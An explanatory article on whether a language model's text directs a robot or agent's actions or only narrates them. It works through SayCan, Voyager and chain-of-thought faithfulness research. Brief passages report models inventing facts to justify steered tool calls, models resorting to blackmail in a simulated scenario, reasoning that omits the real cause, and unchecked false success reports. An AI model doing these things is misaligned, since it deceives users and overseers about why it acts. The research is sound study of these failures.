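# When a language model's text directs an agent's planner and when it only describes the choice

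## Agents that join a language model to a planner

Many robots, driving systems and game-playing agents contain a language model alongside a separate component that works out movements or sequences of moves. In some of these systems, the text helps determine what the machine does. Another component takes the language model's sentence as input, and a different sentence would have led to a different movement. In others, a component that uses no sentences makes the choice, and the language model describes that choice for people to read. The text can look the same in both cases. The difference matters because developers offer such text to users to explain why a machine moved as it did.

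### The parts

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and generates new text by picking likely ones, piece by piece. Many current models also accept images and are called vision-language models (VLMs). A model can give a sensible answer that is useless to a particular robot. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of a kitchen robot whose user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The model may suggest a vacuum cleaner when the kitchen has none, or when the robot cannot operate one. Their system, SayCan, therefore restricted the model to the robot's own skills.

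A skill is a ready-made routine for one short task, labeled in plain words such as "pick up the sponge". Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills for their kitchen robot, including picking up objects, placing them and opening drawers.

A planner is the component that chooses a sequence of actions or subgoals. LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* lists the parts of a planning problem: the possible states of the world, the actions that turn one state into another, a starting state, a goal, and a criterion, which may accept any plan that reaches the goal or only the best one. Its opening section, *Planning to Plan*, notes that the word "planning" means different things to different groups. The classic problem for roboticists is moving a piano from one room to another without hitting anything, while AI researchers are more likely to think of a puzzle with separate moves, such as stacking blocks.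 The kitchen robot faces both problems, because it needs to choose which object to pick up first and find a path for its arm that doesn't knock over the glasses. Task and motion planning methods search for both answers together. A planner can use search, optimization or a learned network, and a language model can also fill the role.

The controller turns a subgoal or plan into movements. It measures what the body is doing and corrects it, many times a second. (Control theorists often use "controller" for the whole decision maker; in a robot with several layers the word usually has this narrower sense.)

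A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes images and text and outputs robot or vehicle actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that generate control commands and excludes those that only select from a stock of skills. By that definition, SayCan is not a VLA. Gemini Robotics 2 is one, because *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as converting vision and language input into motor control.

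Some vision-language-action models produce a reasoning trace, which is text about the situation and the intended action, before they output the action. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on an earlier generation of these models, the trace contains short steps such as "move the gripper to the left". The model adds each step to its context window, the text and images from which it computes its next output, and then outputs the movement.

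### Why designers join them

The language model contributes general knowledge, so nobody has to program the fact that liquid on a counter should be wiped up with something absorbent. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the user asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. A language model checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then gives the instruction to pack the rain jacket.

Engineers' earlier claim that language models cannot plan is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks modeled on the International Planning Competition, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. When the experimenters replaced every meaningful name in the task descriptions, the model's score fell but stayed competitive. These tasks were symbolic, though. A symbolic task treats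 the sponge as either in the drawer or not, and does not require finding a grasp that fits between the drawer front and the faucet.

Purpose-built search still handles geometric problems better than language models do, at least under time pressure. Mendez-Mendez (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, built 16 planners in which a language model replaced some part of a task and motion planning system, and ran 13,750 trials on problems such as fitting several boxes onto a small square. The versions with a language model succeeded less often and took longer than the engineered originals. Quick answers from the model, which the surrounding system then checked, did at least as well as answers it reasoned about at length in 129 of 132 comparisons. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds and the models were small, fast ones (two versions of Gemini Flash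 and GPT-5 mini), so the result is better evidence about what is practical on a working robot than about what the largest models can do.

The limitations of VLAs are another reason to join the parts. VLAs learn mostly from short recordings of movement. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* that this leaves VLAs weak on long tasks, and that training a vision-language model on movement data often damages its reasoning. A common remedy is to have a model with its reasoning intact give the VLA one short instruction at a time.

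The parts of these agents can run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions. Its slowest layer interprets the scene and the spoken request. A faster network sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and a third, running 1,000 times a second, keeps the body balanced. Hu and colleagues found that consulting the planner every four to eight seconds reduced performance only slightly and saved much computation. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that works out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

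The division of labor is shifting as general-purpose models improve. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat purpose-trained robot policies on many benchmarks without any task-specific training. Some systems now let such a model send movement targets directly to the robot's body, with no skill or VLA in between. These systems still run a local control loop, because a robot that is tipping over must react before the model can finish generating text.

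### One kitchen robot, two wirings

In the earlier kitchen robot example, a drink has spilled on the counter, a sponge is by the sink and a towel is in a closed drawer. A tablet on the wall displays what the robot is doing. The designers could wire the robot in either of two ways.

In the *instructed robot*, the user's request and a camera image go into a language model, which outputs "fetch the sponge". Software passes this sentence to the controller, in this case a VLA, which combines it with the current camera image and moves the arm. When the gripper holds the sponge, the language model receives a new image and produces the next instruction. Hu and colleagues write this arrangement as two probability distributions, one feeding the other:

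- the language model draws an instruction *l* from π_VLM(*l* | **o**, *I*), where **o** is what the robot has observed so far and *I* is the user's request;
- the controller draws an action *a* from π_VLA(*a* | *o*, *l*), where *o* is the current observation.

The instruction *l* is the output of the first line and an input to the second. The tablet shows a copy of it.

In the *narrated robot*, a task and motion planner chooses the actions. It has a model of the kitchen that includes the locations of the puddle and each object, and the effort each action takes. It searches for the sequence of actions that dries the counter with the least effort. That sequence starts with the sponge, because getting the towel would require opening a drawer. The planner sends a path for the arm to the controller. It also sends a record of its choice to a language model, with a request to tell the user what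 is happening. The language model writes "I am fetching the sponge because of the spill", and the sentence goes to the tablet. The language model sends nothing back to the planner or the controller.

A user who looks at the two tablets will struggle to tell which robot is which. A line of code can turn the instructed robot's command, "fetch the sponge", into "I am fetching the sponge", and asking the model for its reason will add a mention of the spill. The order of events does not help either, because the narrated robot's planner chooses before the arm starts to move, so its caption can also appear before the movement. The difference between the robots shows only when somebody interferes with the sentence.

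| | Instructed robot | Narrated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Caption on the tablet | "I am fetching the sponge to clean up the spill." | "I am fetching the sponge because of the spill." |
| What chose the sponge | The language model | The planner |
| Where the sentence goes | To the controller, with a copy to the tablet | To the tablet only |
| Someone changes "sponge" to "towel" before the arm moves | The arm goes for the towel | The arm goes for the sponge, under a caption about a towel |
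| Someone deletes the sentence | The controller has no instruction to carry out | The arm fetches the sponge without a caption |

In the table, the instructed robot's controller obeys its instruction, though real controllers do not always do so. When the controller obeys, the instructed robot's sentence is *upstream text*, text on which the action causally depends. The narrated robot's sentence is *post-hoc narration*, which describes or justifies a choice it did not help produce.

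Both arrangements exist outside the example. The London suitcase robot and the systems that Hu and colleagues tested pass sentences to a VLA. Some other robots follow a behavior tree, a fixed branching structure of checks and actions, and a language model only describes their decisions. Researchers have given the model the tree and its current state so that it can answer users' questions about those decisions. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) object in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* that nothing guarantees such an answer matches what the tree did.

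One robot can also produce more than one kind of text. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, gave a language model control of a mobile arm through a small set of commands. An "act" command names a skill, which the robot's software then executes. A "reflect" command records the model's thinking and has no physical effect. Both kinds of text go into the same log, and a reflection about fetching a screwdriver reads much like the command to fetch one. Occasionally the model explained how to do a task but never issued the command, so the team added a second language model to check the log for such cases. A reflection may still influence the next command, since the model can use it when revising its plan, but the log alone isn't enough to determine whether it did.

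### Reading, editing and vetoing the text

Editing the instructed robot's sentence changes what the robot does. Lima and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked for "any tool I can use to screw with" and the language model chose a screwdriver. The planned grasp would have driven the arm into the table, and the user hit the emergency stop. After releasing it, the user asked for the power drill instead. This request went to the language model, which chose the tool, and the robot picked up the drill. If the language model had only described the choice, it could have replied politely to the request while the arm kept reaching for the screwdriver.

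Vetoes work the same way. A filter that blocks any sentence mentioning a knife keeps the instructed robot from getting an order to fetch one. On the narrated robot, the filter only removes the caption from the tablet, which leaves the user worse off because the arm still goes for the knife without any notice. The emergency stop works on both robots because it acts directly on the motors.

Even text that feeds into the planner can direct an action only while there is still time to change it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* considers a user who interrupts a grasp with "Not the red cup, the blue one." The software has to cancel the grasp and confirm that the arm has stopped and the body is in a suitable position before it dispatches the new action. The robots that Lima and colleagues built checked for interruptions only between actions, so a correction that arrived during a long drive could not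 take effect until the drive ended.

Whether the text directs the planner matters less to a person who only reads it, but it still matters. An accurate caption on the narrated robot is useful and may prompt the user to press the stop button, but errors in the caption are easy to miss. If the instructed robot's sentence names the wrong object, the robot will tend to bring that object, and the user will notice. The narrated robot's caption can be wrong about the reason for years while the robot wipes the counter perfectly well. Even the true caption about the spill omits the closed drawer, which determined whether the robot used the sponge or the towel.

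*Gemini Robotics 1.5* presents reasoning traces as a way to inspect a robot's planned actions and predict its next steps, which assumes that the trace and the movement are connected. Recent work on driving gives reason to check this assumption. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the stated reasoning was only weakly coupled to the driving in four models, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) concluded that the models it covered produce their reasoning in parallel with the trajectory.

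The kitchen robot's wiring diagram shows whether the text directs the action or only describes it. A large neural network that produces both a sentence and a movement has no diagram that detailed, which makes the questions harder. What evidence would show that the text changed the action, when the two might agree only because they came from the same source? Which designs force the executing component to carry out the text, and which let a learned controller ignore it? When a language model describes a choice that another component made, what would make the description faithful, and does an instruction need the same property? A system whose text directs its actions can also drift toward one whose text only describes them, as engineers retrain it or give the controller more information. Can training or checks at run time ensure that the action follows the text?

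## What it means for text to cause an action

Replacing "sponge" with "towel" redirected the instructed robot's arm but not the narrated robot's. To generalize, let *o* be the observation, which includes the sensor data and the user's request, let *z* be the text, and let *a* be the action. The text causes the action if replacing *z* with a different sentence, while *o* stays the same, changes *a* or the probability of *a*.

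### Observing a sentence and setting one

Anyone with a robot's logs can estimate p(*a* | *z*, *o*), the probability of action *a* when the robot observed *o* and the text was *z*. The causal quantity is p(*a* | do(*z* = *z′*), *o*), where "do" means that someone set the text to *z′* regardless of what the language model would have written. The two can differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, because setting a variable cuts it off from its usual causes and so removes any association that came from a shared source.

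Suppose the sponge and the towel are equally close on the counter, and the narrated robot's planner breaks the tie with a coin flip that the log does not record. The caption always names the object that the planner chose, so in the log, the probability of fetching the towel given the caption "towel" is 1. If an engineer types "towel" into the caption, the coin flip still determines the choice, and the probability is 1/2. On the instructed robot, the language model breaks the tie and the controller follows its text, so the probability is 1 whether the model writes "towel" or an engineer types it.

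Even if the log recorded the coin flip as part of *o*, it would provide no evidence about what a different text would do. Whenever the flip selects the sponge, the caption names the sponge, so the log contains no case with the same flip and a different text.

The change must also affect the action only through the text. The encyclopedia's example is a drug trial in which patients feel better because they are being treated, even though the drug does nothing. An engineer who pauses the robot to type in a new sentence risks a similar mistake, because the puddle spreads during the pause and that alone may change the arm's path.

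### Total, direct and indirect effects

An observation can influence the action through the text, without going through it, or both ways. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines these routes separately. In the kitchen, let *o\** be the scene with the towel drawer closed and *o* the scene with it open. Both robots fetch the sponge in *o\** and the towel in *o*, and both texts name the right object. *A*(*o*, *z*) is the action, scored 1 for the towel and 0 for the sponge, and *Z*(*o*) is the text that the scene would normally produce.

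- The total effect is *A*(*o*, *Z*(*o*)) − *A*(*o\**, *Z*(*o\**)). The drawer opens and everything else follows.
- The natural direct effect is *A*(*o*, *Z*(*o\**)) − *A*(*o\**, *Z*(*o\**)). The drawer opens, but the text stays as it was when the drawer was closed.
- The natural indirect effect is *A*(*o\**, *Z*(*o*)) − *A*(*o\**, *Z*(*o\**)). The drawer stays closed, and the robot gets the text that would have gone with the open drawer.

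When chance is involved, each term is an average. The total effect is 1 for both robots, but it is entirely indirect for the instructed robot and entirely direct for the narrated robot. A direct effect means there is a *bypass path*, a route by which observations reach the action without passing through the text.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of treatment is zero, because it is defined with aspirin held at the untreated level, which is none. Treatment does have an effect when aspirin is fixed at a higher dose, which Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. A robot might similarly fetch the towel only when the text names it and the drawer is already open. Both natural effects would then be 0 and the total effect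 1. An engineer who edited the text only in closed-drawer scenes would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

An engineer cannot prove an indirect effect by testing its two links separately. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the case of a hiker who ducks a falling boulder. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the survival. In the kitchen, switching on a lamp might change the text from "fetch the sponge" to "fetch the yellow sponge". Changing the text to "fetch the towel" might change the action. Both links are real, but the lamp does not affect which object the robot fetches.

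### Four grades of dependence

People who call a robot's text "causal" can mean any of four things.

| Grade | What it requires | A kitchen robot with this property |
|---|---|---|
| Wired | A path in the computation runs from the text to the action | The controller receives the sentence, but training has left the sentence with no influence on the arm |
| Responsive | Some change in the text changes the action | The arm stops if there is no sentence, but with any sentence at all it fetches the sponge |
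| Content-sensitive | The action changes with the meaning of the text, beyond its response to a paraphrase | The arm fetches the object that the sentence names, and uses the camera to find it |
| Sole route | Observations reach the action only through the text | The controller has no camera and works from the sentence alone |

When developers have published a system's design, it is easy to check whether the planner takes the generated text as input. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* left the driving system OmniDrive out of its tests because OmniDrive's trajectory planner does not take the generated reasoning as input.

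A responsive robot's text technically counts as upstream, since changing it can change the action. That does not help a user who wants the towel, because editing or vetoing a particular choice requires *content sensitivity*.

The last grade is hard to achieve inside a single network. *CASE* (2026), a method for making a language model's answer depend on its written reasoning, blocks the direct path from the instruction to the answer. According to the method's own analysis, this leaves a gap. The network processed the reasoning text with access to the instruction, so its internal representation of that text can still carry information about the instruction that the words do not. Passing only the words to a separate component closes the gap.

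Even if the text is the only route to the action, its meaning may not matter. If the language model tended to write longer sentences about sponges than about towels, a controller could choose correctly by counting words. Few designers would want the text to be the only route for everything, because the arm needs the camera to find the sponge. A more sensible requirement is that the choice of object reaches the controller only through the text, while the arm's path also depends on the image. The grade therefore applies to a particular feature of the action, such as which object the robot fetches, and other features of the same movement can have different grades.

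### Why agreement is weak evidence

In a hypothetical test, a robot must choose between the sponge and the towel in 1,000 scenes. In 950 of them, the text agrees with the choice the robot would make from its sensors alone. One controller always obeys the text, while another ignores it and always follows the sensors. An experimenter counts how often each controller's action matches the text, then changes the text in every scene to name the other object and counts again.

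| | Controller that obeys the text | Controller that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|
| Action matches the original text | 100% | 95% |
| Action matches the flipped text | 100% | 5% |

The 5% comes from the 50 scenes in which the original text disagreed with the sensors. Flipping the text there makes it agree with them by accident.

The first row of the table is the *follow-through* rate, the share of cases in which the action matches the text. It ranges only from 95%, for a controller that ignores the text, to 100%, for one that always follows it. A controller that follows the text in a random share *w* of scenes, and the sensors in the rest, has a follow-through rate of 0.95 + 0.05*w*. After the flip, it matches the new text at a rate of 0.05 + 0.95*w*. With *w* = 0.5, these rates are 97.5% and 52.5%.

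Ordinary execution errors can erase the five-point difference. If the controller that follows the text picks up the wrong object in 5% of scenes, its follow-through drops to 95%, the same as that of the controller that ignores the text. Their scores still differ after the flip, at 95% for the controller that follows the text and 5% for the one that ignores it.

The 50 natural disagreements do help somewhat to tell the two controllers apart, since the obedient one follows the text in them and the other follows the sensors. But to identify those scenes, an analyst has to know what the robot would have chosen from the sensors alone, and a large network's output doesn't show that. The scenes are also unlikely to be typical. They may have bad lighting or a half-hidden towel.

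### A common cause

Text and action can agree because the same internal features produce both. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in language models that write out their reasoning before answering, and distinguishes four structures. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and only the reasoning shapes the answer. With a common cause, the instruction shapes both, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer. In a full connection, both the instruction and the reasoning affect the answer. In the fourth structure, called isolation, neither affects the answer.

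Bao and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, show that one model can have different causal structures on different tasks. On long additions, it showed the common-cause pattern: corrupting the numbers in its written steps barely changed its score (from 78.2% to 76.4%), but adding a hint at a wrong answer to the instruction, with the steps unchanged, cut the score to 22.8%. On school math word problems, the same kind of corruption cut the score from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the misleading hint had no detectable effect. Bao and colleagues assigned the structures by tests of statistical significance, so they may have missed effects too small to detect in samples of this size.

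*Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses the same four structures for newer reasoning models and describes common-cause text as closer to an explanation of a hidden belief than to reasoning. Such text may still be accurate. For example, the narrated robot's caption and the arm's movement have a common cause, and the caption names the right object every time.

### Two sufficient causes

Suppose the text names the sponge, and the controller has also learned to reach for a sponge whenever it sees a spill. Either the text or the sight of the spill is enough to produce the action, so deleting only the text or masking only the spill in the camera image changes nothing. An experimenter who ran only these two tests would find no cause. Mueller gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the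 bottle. In a related case, called preemption, one cause keeps a backup inactive, and the backup takes over when the first cause is removed.

Replacing a text with a contrary one can reveal an influence that deleting it misses. If "towel" sends the arm to the towel, the text helped cause the action, even though the robot could have managed without it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar difference between deletion and replacement in five small language models on four yes-or-no tasks. When they replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning with a mistake in it, the models often followed it. On a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Cox and colleagues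 treat the first result as evidence that the model had formed its answer beforehand, and the second as evidence about whether text can override that answer.

Mueller recommends intervening on combinations of causes. Geneticists do this when they suspect that one gene complex backs up another. They hold the backup inactive and vary the first, then disable the first and vary the backup. For the kitchen robot, an experimenter could blur the spill and change the sentence, then fix the sentence to something neutral, such as "fetch something absorbent", and vary the scene.

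### A choice that precedes the text

A model may choose an action before it writes the text that precedes that action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a software tool. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the decision from the model's internal activations just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the probe scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

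To test whether these activations influenced the decision, the team averaged them separately over cases with and without a tool call and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to the activations made the model more likely to call a tool, and subtracting it made a call less likely. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, these changes reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction (the abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%). A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

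The written reasoning often changed to fit the action. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3 normally explained that it could not play music. Under the push, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two language models judged such changes. On one benchmark, their judgments agreed on 58 cases in which the push had made Qwen3 call a tool. In 53 of these, they found that the reasoning relied on invented facts, values or user wishes.

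These experiments show that something present before the text influences the action, but they do not rule out that the text influences it too. The push stayed on while the model wrote its reasoning and its decision, so it could have changed the action through the text, independently of it, or both. The text may have carried part of the effect, since the strongest push toward tools reversed 62% of Qwen3's decisions on the same benchmark with reasoning on and 29% with it off. But reasoning also made the output longer, which gave the push more steps on which to act, so this comparison does not establish that the text contributed.

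Text can cause an action even when the choice came before the text. For example, a cook may decide on the sponge and then shout "sponge" to an assistant, who fetches it. The shout determines what the assistant does, even though the cook had already decided.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning text influences a model's answer in *Thought Branches*. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer and collected reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then added this reasoning, a sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint was acting through the text, so the text was a cause of the answer, but it explained the answer poorly because it left out the hint.

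### When the edit itself changes the system

All these tests give a model text that it did not write. A critic can object that the model may treat such text differently from its own, so the tests would show how the system handles tampering rather than how it normally works.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this objection. The team had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in written steps, and changed a digit in one step to see whether the next number changed accordingly. It did in 39.3% of cases on average, but in only 21.1% for one of the steps. The team then repeated the test on that step after freezing the model's attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes. The next number changed accordingly in 73.3% of cases when attention was frozen at values from unedited runs,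 and in 14.7% when it was frozen at values from edited runs. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the faulty number and draws its answer from elsewhere, so a step that matters in normal operation can look unimportant when tested.

Freezing attention is also an intervention, so the 73.3% is not a clean measurement of normal operation either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common methods of altering a network's internal state, and all three produced states unlike those that arise naturally. The steering experiments on tool calls may have the same problem.

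Artificial edits can also mislead in the opposite direction. A controller may swerve because a sentence has an unfamiliar form, and an experimenter may take this for a response to its meaning. The usual safeguard is a paraphrase control. The driving study of counterfactuals defines the effect of an edit as

Δ = D(*a*_edit, *a*_own) − D(*a*_paraphrase, *a*_own),

where D is a distance between two trajectories and *a*_own is the trajectory that follows the model's own text. If an edit from "sponge" to "towel" shifts the gripper's path by 12 centimeters and a paraphrase shifts it by 10, only 2 centimeters count as a response to meaning. The paraphrase enters the model by the same route as the edit, so any disturbance from the insertion itself cancels out. Deleting the text or replacing it with a row of dots helps to identify a system that is responsive without being content-sensitive. Two of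 the four driving models in that study reacted more to those changes than to changes in meaning.

The paraphrase control addresses only half of the objection. A paraphrase still fits the scene, but a contrary edit may conflict with the camera image or with earlier text. If the model gives the edit less weight because of that conflict, subtracting the paraphrase's effect does not correct for it, and Δ comes out too low.

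As a remedy, Macar and colleagues let the model write the alternative. In a simulated scenario where models sometimes resorted to blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts changed the blackmail rate little. When they resampled from that point and the model itself produced sentences with the same kinds of meaning, the rate changed much more, in some cases falling to zero. A robot experimenter can get closer to this condition by testing scenes where both choices are reasonable, with the sponge and the towel in plain view, so that the language model could have written either instruction.

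How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. To learn whether the robot's own sentence causes its movement in normal operation, an experimenter needs edits that the robot treats like its own text. A user who wants to correct the robot gives it text it didn't write anyway. If the controller ignores "towel" because the sentence looks out of place, the user gets the sponge, whether or not the original sentence caused the movement.

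## Text that an executor has to carry out

A controller can ignore the word "towel" only if it can get its target from another source. Many designs rule this out by making the text the only source of subgoals for the executor, the component that carries it out. The executor may be a set of trained skills, an interpreter that runs program code, or a search program that solves the problem it receives, and it does nothing without a command. In these systems, an engineer can trace the text's influence on the action through the connections between components. It is harder to work out which of a system's many texts have this influence and how much of the behavior they determine.

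### How SayCan picks a skill

In SayCan, the kitchen robot that Ahn and colleagues built, the language model does not compose the next step freely. It scores a fixed list of skill descriptions, such as "find a sponge". Each choice takes four steps:

1. The software gives the language model the user's request and the steps so far. For each skill, the model calculates the probability that the skill's description comes next.
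2. For each skill, a value function estimates the probability that the skill would succeed if the robot started it now. The value function is a network that learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It bases its estimate on the current camera image.
3. The software multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the largest product.
4. The robot carries out the skill, and the software adds its description to the list of steps. The process then repeats until the winning description is "done".

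With *i* for the user's request, *s* for the state of the world, ℓ for a skill's description and *c* for the skill's success, the rule is

p(progress | *i*, *s*, ℓ) ∝ p(*c* | *s*, ℓ) · p(ℓ | *i*).

This holds if a failed skill contributes nothing and a successful one contributes with the probability the language model gave it.

Suppose the user has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of the robot's sight. With invented numbers, and only three skills to choose from, the scores might be:

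| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "go to the table" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Picking up the sponge gets the highest score from the language model but ranks last overall, because the robot is unlikely to pick up a sponge it cannot see. The robot looks for the sponge instead. If the sponge had been in view and the value function had given picking it up a 0.8, the product would have been 0.40, and the robot would have chosen to pick it up.

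The language model's scores are still a cause of the action. Suppose the model had shifted 0.2 of its probability from "find a sponge" to "pick up the sponge". The products would then be 0.07 for picking up the sponge, 0.09 for finding one and 0.16 for going to the table, so the robot would drive to the table. The language model's scores alone would not explain that trip, since the shift raised only the score for picking up the sponge.

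Both scores mattered in the real kitchen too. Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 requests and asked three people to judge whether the chosen skills could fulfill each one. With both scores, the plan was right for 84% of requests. Without the value functions, it was right for 67%. On the 11 requests that depended most on the robot's current situation, removing the value functions reduced the number of correct plans from seven to two. Replacing the language model, PaLM, with a smaller one, FLAN, reduced the overall rate to 70%.

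SayCan converts the winning skill description into numbers that encode its meaning and feeds them to the network that moves the robot. This network also receives the camera image, and a learned controller can ignore its command, so receiving the description does not prove that the network follows it. But SayCan's controller had little other information about what to do. When the team gave it the user's whole request instead of a skill description, it completed none of the 101 tasks. It failed even on simple requests such as "Let go of the coke can", so unfamiliar wording was probably part of the problem.

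A robot can choose the right command and still fail to complete the task. In the mock kitchen where the team had trained the skills, the robot planned 84% of the requests correctly and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. After the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

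SayCan's list of steps records the commands it has run. It adds "pick up the sponge" to the list after running the skill, without checking that the gripper holds a sponge, so the language model scores the next step as though the pickup had worked. The value functions can partly correct for this, since a robot with an empty gripper should get a low score for putting the sponge down.

In one variant, the language model writes an explanation before it scores the skills. When asked for a fruit-flavored drink without caffeine, it wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the robot's plan was to find and deliver one. The explanation is included in the scoring prompt, so it could influence the choice. Ahn and colleagues report that it helped with requests containing "not" or "without", which the basic system handled badly. But they showed only a few successful examples and did not test whether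 the robot would bring something else if the explanation were replaced with a contrary one.

### Voyager: many texts, one program

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a world made of blocks. Voyager consists largely of calls to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a different prompt for each role.

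The cycle starts with the curriculum, a call in which GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, its surroundings and a list of past tasks, and writes a line of reasoning followed by a task such as "Obtain a wood log." Another call turns the task into a numbered plan and then a JavaScript function, which runs in the game. A third call, the critic, receives the task and the agent's new state and returns reasoning, a verdict of true or false, and advice in case of failure. After a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the code, for up to four rounds in all. After a success, the smaller model GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function, and the function goes into a skill library. For each new task, the software retrieves the five functions whose descriptions fit best and puts them in the prompt.

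Voyager produces at least nine kinds of text, and changing them has different effects:

| Text | Effect on the current attempt | Effect afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum's reasoning | May shape the task, which comes right after it | None beyond the task |
| Task | Tells GPT-4 what to program and the critic what to check | Joins the list of completed or failed tasks |
| Plan | May shape the code, which comes right after it | None beyond the code, since the next prompt leaves the plan out |
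| Code | Determines the commands that the game receives | Becomes a reusable skill if the critic approves |
| Comments in the code | None | Reach GPT-4 again along with the code |
| Chat messages | Appear in the game's chat | Reach GPT-4 in the next round |
| Critic's verdict | Ends the task or triggers another round | Determines whether the code enters the library |
| Critic's advice | None, since the code has already run | Reaches GPT-4 in the next round |
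| Skill's description | None | Determines when the software retrieves the skill |

The code is the only one of these texts that the executor has to carry out. Changing "oak_log" to "spruce_log" in a line that mines wood makes the agent look for a different kind of tree. When the code names something that does not exist, the interpreter stops with an error rather than substituting something else. GPT-4 once wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, which the game does not have. The interpreter returned an error, and in the next round GPT-4 changed the program to craft a wooden axe.

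Comments are notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. The interpreter skips them, so deleting every comment would not change the current attempt. But GPT-4 receives the comments whenever the function reappears in a prompt, and there they can work as instructions. For example, a comment in Voyager's standard prompt recommends searching downward for iron because iron ore is usually underground. A function that works but has a wrong comment could also enter the library, because the critic judges the result in the game. GPT-4 might later rely on that comment when writing new code. Wang and colleagues did not test how much comments matter.

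Chat messages have a similar delayed effect. One function in the library walks the agent to water, uses a bucket on it and posts "Filled the bucket with water." without checking whether the bucket is full. If the attempt failed, the false message would still go into GPT-4's next prompt. The critic would not rely on the message, because its prompt includes the agent's inventory but not the chat.

GPT-3.5 writes a skill's description after the function has run, so the text only describes that attempt. It can influence later attempts, though, because the software finds skills by their descriptions. In a test with 309 retrievals, the right skill was among the top five 96.5% of the time. A misleading description could keep a good function out of the prompt or bring in an unsuitable one.

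The code can send the agent to a spot next to a certain block, but a pathfinding program built into the game interface works out the steps. The route is therefore not determined by any text, and the task, plan and code don't explain why the agent walked around the left side of a lake, for example.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of the system mattered by removing or replacing it and counting how many different items the agent found. The full system found 63 items in 160 rounds of prompting. When tasks came from a random list instead of the curriculum, the count fell by 93%. This test comes closest to an intervention on text, because GPT-4 still received a task sentence, but one from a different source. Many of the random tasks were too hard at that point in the game, which probably explains most of the drop.

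Removing the critic reduced the number of items the agent found by 73%. But the critic gives advice and also signals when to move on, so this experiment doesn't show how much the wording of the advice contributed. Without the skill library, progress leveled off in the later stages. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code instead of GPT-4, the agent found less than a fifth as many items. None of these experiments removed only the written plan. The team ran each method only three times, so the percentages are rough.

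*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), a successor to Voyager, gave a similar agent screenshots so that it could build structures such as walls and pyramids. In 50 building tests, the critic reported 20 successes, but a manual check found 18, and both errors involved pyramids. In normal operation, a false success like these causes the agent to store a faulty program as a proven skill.

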